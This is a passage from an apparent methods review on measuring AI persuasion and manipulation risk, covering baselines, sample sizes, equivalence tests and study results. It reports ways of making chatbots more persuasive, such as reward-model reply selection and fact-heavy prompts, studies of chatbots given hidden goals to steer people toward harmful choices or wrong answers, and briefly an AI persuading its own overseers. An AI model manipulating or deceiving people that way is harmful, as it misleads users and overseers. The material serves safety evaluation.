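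Earlier experiments found less benefit from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial issues in the United States, in which interactive messages and messages tailored to the reader weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe such studies as smaller than theirs, and a small sample can easily miss a difference of three points on a 100-point scale. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* cautiously suggests that conversations of several turns may have advantages over single messages.

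But the advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' study may come from the amount of material rather than from the interaction. A nine-minute conversation contains much more than a 200-word message. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. At that rate, about ten more claims would account for the three-point gap between GPT-4o's conversation and its message. This assumes that a claim on a page is as persuasive as a claim in a chat, which the study didn't test. The assumption does fit Altay and colleagues' experiment on genetically modified food, in which a page containing all of the chatbot's arguments worked about as well as the chatbot. A fair static-text baseline should therefore contain roughly as many claims as the conversation, even if that makes it long.

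People may not finish longer texts or conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey. By their figures for GPT-4o, a campaign would change opinions more with the short message if fewer than two-thirds as many people held the conversation as read the message.

### Model size, training and prompts

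An earlier-model baseline can also mislead if testers assume that persuasiveness rises steadily with a model's size. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in initial training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasiveness. Among models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had trained further with their own methods, the relationship was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

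Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, mattered more than scale. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though both were the same size. According to the researchers' trend line, a developer would need more than 100 times the computing power to get the same gain from scale. An update to an existing product can therefore change its persuasiveness more than a new, much larger model would, and a developer who tests only major releases could miss the change.

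The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This added 2.3 points on average for two versions of Meta's Llama, but only 0.6 points for models that companies had already finished training. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

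In Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, the reward model raised the effect of the smaller Llama from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download this Llama, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-4o adds about three points over the untuned Llama but nothing over the tuned one. The right comparison depends on whose misuse the evaluators are worried about. A scammer who can't train models would gain from GPT-4o, but a government propaganda unit with a few engineers might not need it.

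Prompts had a similar effect to training. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the chatbot personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

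The small effect of personal information resembles Google DeepMind's finding that telling a chatbot to use manipulative tactics made little difference to most outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them many apparent reasons to agree.

Whether that counts as rational persuasion depends on whether the reasons are true. A language model, checked against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the conversations as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

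The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and counting the false ones separately did not improve the prediction. A safety test therefore needs to report both the effect on belief and the accuracy of the claims, for the chatbot and for the text it is compared with. If a leaflet moves people 6 points with accurate claims and a chatbot moves them 16 points with 30% false ones, reporting only the effect on belief would leave out the difference in accuracy.

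Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include any human persuaders. They suggest that AI could outdo even elite ones, because no person can produce so many facts so quickly, but they inferred this from the pattern in their data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later tested AI against people, including world champion debaters.

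## Building a trivial-bot baseline

A trivial bot has the same advantages over a leaflet as any chatbot, such as replying and holding people's attention. Testers who want to know what a frontier model's capability contributes can therefore have one group of participants, called an arm, talk to a trivial bot instead.

### Choosing the bot

Suppose a frontier model is promoting a risky investment fund and a participant asks what would happen in a recession. The table compares five bots that testers could use in the comparison arm.

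| Bot | What it does with the question | What it shares with the frontier model | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Sends the next prepared message regardless | Taking turns, time spent | Any response to what people type |
| ELIZA-style rules | Finds the word "recession" and sends the reply attached to it | The above, plus replies that seem to fit | Understanding |
| Menu of prepared answers | Displays a written answer when the person picks the question from a list | Relevant answers | Free conversation |
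| Small, old language model | Writes its own answer, perhaps a poor one | Free conversation | Much of the knowledge and fluency |
| Frontier model told to be neutral | Explains the risk fairly | Knowledge and fluency | The goal of persuading |

Only the script, the ELIZA-style rules and the menu are trivial bots in the strict sense. The small model is closer to an earlier-model baseline. The neutral version of the frontier model shows what the instruction to persuade adds, but not whether a cruder program could have persuaded people just as well.

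Testers also have to decide who writes the bot's arguments. If the bot uses the same arguments as the static text, the difference between those two arms comes from the conversation. If its arguments are better, the difference also reflects their quality. A stricter control would replay messages the frontier model sent to somebody else, which keeps the quality of the writing and removes only the fit to the person.

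Even two rule-based bots can perform differently. In *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 112 older adults to discuss a personal problem with ELIZA or MYLO, a newer program that also picks out key terms and replies with questions. They gave both bots the same screen layout so that people would judge the conversation and not the interface. Two weeks later, average distress on a 0-to-10 scale had fallen from 6.2 to 3.2 with MYLO and from 6.0 to 4.2 with ELIZA.

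Without the ELIZA arm, readers might have credited MYLO with the whole three-point fall in distress, even though ELIZA's users improved by almost two points. But the trial had no arm without a chatbot, and problems often fade on their own, so we can't tell whether either program helped. People also rated MYLO about twice as helpful as ELIZA (2.9 and 1.4 out of 10), a much wider gap than the one in distress, so users' ratings of a bot are a poor substitute for measuring its effects on them.

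### Splitting the total effect

With enough arms, testers can divide a model's total effect into steps. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Arm | Success rate | Increase | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 4% | | |
| Static text | 10% | 6 points | The arguments |
| Trivial bot | 16% | 6 points | Having something that replies |
| Earlier model | 19% | 3 points | What an older language model adds to a script |
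| Frontier model | 22% | 3 points | What changed in the new release |

The frontier model's uplift is 18 percentage points over no contact, but only 6 over the trivial bot. Someone could truthfully write in a press release that the model makes people five and a half times as likely to act, even though a program with no understanding of language produces two-thirds of the uplift.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used successive arms in this way. They secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. Random choice would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The share of people who chose one was 22.4% with a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 26.8% with a chatbot that displayed them first but described them neutrally, and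 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people.

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot therefore added 4.4 points, and the instruction to persuade added 34.4. This is good evidence that the persuasion mattered far more than the chat window. It doesn't show that the persuasion needed a frontier model, because a script that called every sponsored book a gripping bestseller might have produced much of the same increase. The stakes were also low, since most people in every arm gave up their chosen book for a dollar.

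The size of each step can depend on the order in which testers change things. Suppose the static text and the trivial bot in the invented example both use arguments written by a person, and that a text written by the frontier model would persuade 12%. There are then two routes from the person's text (10%) to a conversation with the frontier model (22%):

- Adding a conversation first gives 6 points (10% to 16%), and switching to the frontier model gives another 6 (16% to 22%).
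- Switching to the frontier model's writing first gives 2 points (10% to 12%), and adding a conversation gives another 10 (12% to 22%).

Both routes add up to 12 points, but conversation accounts for 6 of them on one route and 10 on the other. Both numbers are correct, because the frontier model uses conversation better than the script does, so part of the effect comes from combining that model with conversation. Testers can detect this by running all four arms. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment with a similar design, which crossed human and bot persuaders with static and interactive messages.

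### How many people each comparison needs

Small differences are expensive to detect. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

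The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. Since the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Frontier model (22%) compared with | Difference | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| No contact (4%) | 18 points | about 51 |
| Static text (10%) | 12 points | about 143 |
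| Trivial bot (16%) | 6 points | about 670 |
| Earlier model (19%) | 3 points | about 2,840 |

A study with 51 people per arm can show that the model has some effect, but it is far too small to show whether the new release is worse than the last one. Akbulut and colleagues ran one of the larger manipulation studies, with about 1,100 people per arm within each subject. With the invented rates, a study of that size would almost always detect the difference between the frontier model and the trivial bot, but it would detect the difference between the frontier model and the earlier model only about four times in ten.

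Jones and Bergen ran into this problem in their 2024 Turing test. They predicted that GPT-4 would pass more often than GPT-3.5, but the four-point difference they found wasn't significant. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 2,450 judges per model, and they had about 100.

Testers can save money by measuring belief on a scale before and after, since a yes-or-no outcome discards information. They shouldn't, however, reuse the trivial-bot result from an older study with different participants to cut costs.

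### When a difference isn't significant

Suppose that 44 of 200 people (22%) act after talking to a frontier model, and 40 of 200 (20%) act after talking to a trivial bot. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to +10 percentage points, so a test this small can't rule out that the model adds as much as ten points. A developer might still report, without adequate support, that the model is no more manipulative than a script.

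Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. They recommend an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference big enough to matter:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, meaning the smallest difference that would matter. In this example it is 5 percentage points.
2. Test whether the data rule out the possibility that the frontier model is better than the trivial bot by 5 points or more.
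3. Test whether they rule out the possibility that it is worse by 5 points or more.
4. If the data rule out both, treat the two as equivalent within that margin.

Running both tests at 5% significance is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. With 200 people per arm, the interval runs from −4.7 to +8.7, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 people per arm and the same success rates, it runs from −0.1 to +4.1, and the developer can conclude that any difference is smaller than 5 points.

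Step 2 matters most for safety, because a frontier model that is less manipulative than a script isn't a problem. The step still needs a large sample. If both bots have a true success rate of 22%, the full equivalence test needs about 1,180 people per arm for 80% power.

The margin has to be set first, because anyone can establish equivalence by choosing a generous margin afterwards. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard guide to the method, recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing the margin, because it depends on what will follow from the result. Five points may be reasonable for a study of book recommendations, but it would be reckless for a chatbot that millions of people ask about their savings.

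### An experiment with psychological strategies

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether expert tactics make a manipulative chatbot more effective. They gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

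All the chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of 11 psychological strategies, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. The table shows the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option, as reported in the paper's abstract.

| Decisions | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with strategies |
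|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's results section gives different financial figures, 28.3% for the neutral agent and 61.4% for the manipulative agent. These are probably correct, because they add up to 100% with the other categories of decision. With either set of figures, the hidden goal made a large difference, and adding the list of strategies made no visible further difference. Similarly, the instruction to use manipulative tactics added little in Google DeepMind's study.

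The plain manipulative agent was not a trivial bot, so its results don't show that a trivial bot would have done as well. It ran on a capable model, received each participant's personality traits, and had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions before replying. GPT-4o may also have been able to use most of the 11 strategies without the list. The experiment shows that a manipulator needs to add little to a model like this, which is a separate worry.

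The researchers also didn't show that the two manipulative agents were equally effective. They report a P value of 1.00 for the difference, partly because they corrected for making several comparisons. Without that correction, it would have been about 0.79. Each agent took part in 114 financial decisions, and a rough 90% confidence interval for the effect of adding the strategies runs from −12 to +9 percentage points. The true interval may well be wider, because each person made three decisions. The strategies could therefore have helped or hurt by an amount that most people would care about.

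The neutral agent gave good advice, and 31.7% of financial decisions shifted towards the best option after people talked to it, compared with about 5% after they talked to the manipulative agents. The gap between the neutral and manipulative agents therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A control group that rated the options twice without talking to anyone would have separated these two effects.

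### What people expect from a bot

Some of a chatbot's effect comes from what people believe about it. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3 and a version of ELIZA. In the study, 310 people talked to one of the bots about mental health for about half an hour. Beforehand, the researchers told them that the bot cared about them, had no motives, or was manipulative, but the bots were the same whatever people heard.

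According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who heard that the bot was caring believed it, compared with only 44% of those who heard that it was manipulative. People then rated the bot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| What people heard | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| The bot is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |
| The bot has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| The bot is caring | 5.13 | 1.83 |

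The description clearly changed how much people trusted GPT-3. With ELIZA, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People hardly trusted ELIZA, and they strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense. It seems a kind description can't make people trust a bot that talks nonsense.

Scientific American reported that expectations had no effect with ELIZA. That is true of what the researchers told people about the bot, but the few people who came away believing ELIZA was caring trusted it more (3.13) than those who decided it was manipulative (1.35). Some of those who thought it was caring may have reached that conclusion because they had a better conversation.

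These results are a real example of how the order of the steps affects the size of each one. Going from a "manipulative" ELIZA to a "caring" GPT-3 raises trust by 3.11 points. If we change the description first, the description contributes −0.19 and the model 3.30. If we change the model first, the model contributes 1.79 and the description 1.32. The comparison between the bots is only rough, because the researchers analysed them as separate experiments and the ELIZA group was somewhat younger. Trust also isn't the same as persuasion, but if persuasion works similarly, a developer who introduces every bot as a "trusted adviser" will measure a larger uplift for the frontier model than one who introduces every bot with a warning.

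### How the comparison can go wrong

The easiest way to spoil a trivial-bot baseline is to use a weak bot. ELIZA's original script doesn't argue for anything, so a frontier model that beat it at selling an investment fund would only have beaten a program that made no sales pitch. Researchers who want a dramatic result have an incentive to choose such a bot, while developers who want to release a model have an incentive to choose a very good script, which makes the model's uplift look small. Jones and Bergen concede that someone could always demand a more stringent baseline than ELIZA. One remedy is to have a separate team write the script, with a fixed budget and the goal of persuading as many people as possible, and to publish the script with the results.

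The time people spend with each bot is hard to equalise. Bennion and colleagues suggested a maximum of 20 minutes, but people spent an average of 24 minutes with MYLO and 15 with ELIZA. Pataranutaporn and colleagues set everyone the same half-hour task, but the conversations with ELIZA contained almost twice as many messages as those with GPT-3. Sabour and colleagues came closest to a match, with conversations of about 11 turns for every agent. Forcing the times to be equal can also hide some of a frontier model's persuasive effect, because keeping people talking may be part of what makes it persuasive. Testers could require the same minimum time in every arm, let people continue if they want to, and report how long they stayed.

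Reply speed matters for the same reason. A script can answer instantly, while a person or a large model takes longer. Jones and Bergen delayed the language models' messages according to their length, but some judges still used timing as a clue. One was certain a real person was a machine, partly because the replies were slow, and another was certain GPT-4 was human because it "took a while" to look something up.

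Every arm should also give people the same information about what they are talking to, although labels don't always matter much. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books as sponsored, the share who chose one fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be due to chance. Even with identical labels, many participants will realise within a few messages that the simple bot is following a script. Testers should leave that difference in, because it is a real difference between the bots.

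Some requests are too easy or too hard to reveal a difference between a trivial bot and a frontier model. If the trivial bot gets 95% of people to agree to something, the frontier model can't add more than five points. Odds ratios also inflate small gains near this ceiling. A rise from 95% to 98% gives an odds ratio of about 2.6, while a rise from 19% to 22%, also three points, gives about 1.2. Researchers can use a small pilot to find a request of suitable difficulty. In their pilot, Salvi and colleagues found that almost everyone would take $2 instead of their book, so they lowered the offer to $1, and about 35% kept the book.

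Simulated participants would make all of these arms much cheaper, but they may not respond to crude and sophisticated bots as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models with members of an online forum who confirmed which replies had changed their minds. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals, and more to signs of credibility and superficial formatting. A simulation might therefore overstate the effect of a frontier model's neat, authoritative paragraphs and understate the effect of a script that makes people feel guilty, which would exaggerate the frontier model's uplift. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with a trivial bot.

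### Published evaluations

No published manipulation evaluation of a frontier model appears to have included a trivial-bot arm. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with flip cards, and Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation. Salvi and colleagues used a search engine and a neutral chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used an unrelated video and a political video of 30 to 60 seconds, much shorter than its typical chatbot conversation, which had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) has the same kinds of arms. The closest precedent is Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA, but their judges were trying to spot a machine, and nobody was trying to change their minds about anything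 else.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. A script needs almost no computing power, and another arm of the same size in Google DeepMind's study would have required about 3,400 more participants, increasing the sample by a third.

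## Comparing AI with human persuaders

The result of comparing a model with human persuaders depends on who those people are. A model might be more persuasive than a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online) but less persuasive than a good salesperson.

### Choosing the human

The most useful comparison is usually with whoever would otherwise do the job. Propagandists who want hundreds of fake citizens in comment threads would hire cheap labour, so crowd workers are a fair baseline for that threat. For a shopping assistant that earns money on each sale, testers need people paid by results, because motivation is part of what makes a salesperson effective. For a chatbot that might replace a campaign's canvassers, the baseline should be professional canvassers, and for romance fraud it should be practised fraudsters.

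An AI system that tries to talk its own overseers into a bad decision is a harder case. The fairest baseline would be a highly skilled persuader who has had time to prepare and argues with people who know the subject.

Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit, so researchers mostly started with them.

### Written arguments in 2024

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The company asked three people to write an argument of about 250 words for each of 56 claims on topics such as the regulation of AI companions, and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Its models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The human arguments shifted readers' ratings the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, could have been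 due to chance.

Anthropic averaged each model's score over four prompts. The prompt that let the model invent facts worked best overall, and a propagandist could use that prompt every time, so the average probably understates how persuasive the model could be when misused.

The study also had a control for careless answers. Some readers saw AI-written arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This suggests that people weren't changing their answers at random. They may still have wanted to please the researchers, since someone might politely move from 4 to 5 on AI companions but refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C. Pairing the original 56 claims with an irrelevant text would have been a better test.

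*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes four persuasion tasks for Google's Gemini models. Only one task had a human baseline, and in that task people were significantly more effective than the models.

### Debates with personal information

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent without this information.

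| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The paper also expresses the first result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, a figure calculated from the odds ratio (1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644). It leaves out cases where GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 won 64% of its debates or changed 64% of people's minds. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal information moved people 0.36 points further on a five-point scale than a human did.

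Only GPT-4 with personal information clearly beat the humans, but the information may have helped a lot or not at all. The original paper credited the information. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) then fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information is no longer significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04). In Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger 2025 study, personal information added less than half a point out of 100.

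The human baseline was also weak. Participants received a flat fee however persuasive they were, and those with personal information got no extra time to use it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been told to defend, so the human opponents weren't hard to beat. But GPT-4 was at a disadvantage too, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more.

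### Persuaders paid to succeed

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. The quiz takers chatted with either a human, who earned money for steering them to a particular answer, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

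| Quiz takers' situation | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

When Claude argued for wrong answers, it lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did. People got 44.9% of the questions wrong when Claude was misleading them, but the group that worked alone also got about 30% wrong, so counting every wrong answer as a success for Claude would triple its apparent effect.

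This is better evidence about deception than most experiments offer, because the researchers knew which answers were false. However, they warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, which a real deceiver would not do.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and the lead fell by about a point per question. The human persuaders' effectiveness didn't change. Liu and colleagues think people learned to distrust Claude after catching it in a lie. When quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, the rate at which they later followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A scammer who lied only when it mattered might keep people's trust for longer than a chatbot that lied about half the time.

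A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared the model with the humans from the first experiment on the question types that both experiments used. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek was followed by 34.7% of participants, compared with 28.2% for the humans, but it was not significantly better overall. Because the participants came from two separate experiments, some of the difference may come from them rather than from the persuaders.

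The prospect of payment didn't get the humans to write much. They averaged 14 words per question, and Claude averaged 70.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used much stronger human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a human or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

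| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected crowd workers | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
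| 43 of the debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

A model that moved attitudes by 7 points would beat the random crowd workers, roughly tie with the canvassers and lose to the debaters. Pay was a poor guide to skill, since the canvassers did no better than the selected crowd workers despite earning almost six times as much per hour. The selected crowd workers had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

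The debaters had good reason to do well. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, they chose the policy stances themselves, and the best performer won £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI, read its prompt and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they used about 50% more factual claims, but their effect on attitudes rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, but about half of that change came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

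The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. Each debater held only about 20 conversations, so estimates for individuals are rough, but there was no sign that any human reliably did better than the AI.

In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The canvassers may well have done better in person, where refusing is more awkward.

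Most of the effect on attitudes didn't last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An evaluation that measures attitudes only straight after the conversation would miss this.

### Whether the meta-analysis still holds

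These results seem to contradict *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, in which Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The difference, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples.

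The average combines very different experiments. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single written messages, not conversations. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to account for this variation with a model that included the AI system, the subject and the format. The results suggested that AI does much better in conversation. But, as they acknowledge, a model with that many factors can fit 12 results almost by accident. The model also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe.

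In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents address nearly the same question and got a g of 0.14 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. They describe this as close to the original result, but the change seems meaningful, since the new interval excludes zero and the two intervals barely overlap. The rerun is still weak evidence, because it allowed comparisons with any message that a language model hadn't written, and one of its eight studies measured which messages people preferred, not which persuaded them.

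Attitudes in a similar British experiment had a spread of about 25 points on a 100-point scale, so the top of the meta-analysis's interval corresponds roughly to an AI lead of 2.3 points. The AI's leads over the five groups of human persuaders ranged from 4.1 to 8.2 points, all well above that. The near-zero average was a fair summary of the studies available in early 2025, but it no longer describes conversations with frontier models. It may still hold for short written messages, which the newer experiments didn't test.

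### Message length and speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test how much these differences mattered, the researchers slowed some of the AI models down and told them to write messages about as long as the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6), and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

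Earlier studies partly fit this pattern. In the quiz, Claude wrote about five times as much as the paid persuaders and beat them. Anthropic asked both its models and its human writers for 250 words, and its best model only matched the human writers. The exception is GPT-4 with personal information, which wrote less than its human opponents and still beat them.

Liu and colleagues suggested instead that Claude persuaded people by sounding certain, with words like "completely" and "totally". But in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and was still more persuasive. The amount of information looks like the better explanation, although the test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

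Testers should ideally run the AI both with and without these limits. The limited version shows whether the model argues better per word than a person. The unlimited version is closer to most real threats, since a propagandist has no reason to slow a chatbot down. Text-message campaigns are an exception, because long messages would look odd.

### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Labels don't seem to remove AI's persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages about policies moved people by 9.74 points on average, and whether a label attributed them to an AI or a human made no significant difference. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

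*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one, and an equivalence test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label added little information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group said they had been talking to an AI.

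A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. This cut the effect to 6.3 points. This group chatted for slightly longer than the unlabelled group, so the smaller effect wasn't due to people leaving early. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something would probably make anyone suspicious.

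Disclosure matters for human baselines because people usually know what a canvasser or salesperson wants. If disclosure had halved the AI's effect in the experiments with debaters but left the debaters' effect unchanged, the AI would have been less persuasive than the debaters. But people would probably also resist a debater more if they had read the debater's instructions. None of these studies tested human persuaders with the same disclosure.

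### Standards for human baselines

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that claims of "super-human" AI often rest on poor human baselines. They drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, and used it to review 115 published ones. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between humans and AI.

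McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, built on that work in a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. The advice they draw from Wei and colleagues includes the following:

- Recruit enough people, ideally by calculating the number in advance, and avoid a biased sample.
- Say what kind of "expert" took part.
- Report human and AI results with comparable statistics and their uncertainty.
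- Disclose any differences between the human test and the AI test.
- Give people suitable time, tools and incentives, and try to match the conditions a real attacker would have.

Reports often omit details of how the human baseline was run. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed reports on 101 tests of how well AI understands images. Of the 49 that had a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. Poor test conditions tend to make the AI look more dangerous than it is, because people perform worse when they are tired, rushed or bored.

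If a report has no human baseline, STREAM requires developers to explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative, and to offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. STREAM warns about comparing the score with those of earlier models, because each increase can be small even when the absolute level has become dangerous.

The standard is voluntary and covers only what developers report, not the quality of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. If it covered manipulation, Google DeepMind would have to justify the lack of human persuaders in its study of Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier findings that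 AI can out-persuade paid persuaders and political consultants. Those findings might justify the omission for the policy task, but they don't show how well a person would have sold the risky fund.

### Applying the standards to the expert study

The experiments with debaters and canvassers are a good test of these criteria because few persuasion studies have human baselines that took as much effort.

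| Criterion | What the researchers did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the people and how they were recruited | Described each group's experience and selection | Yes |
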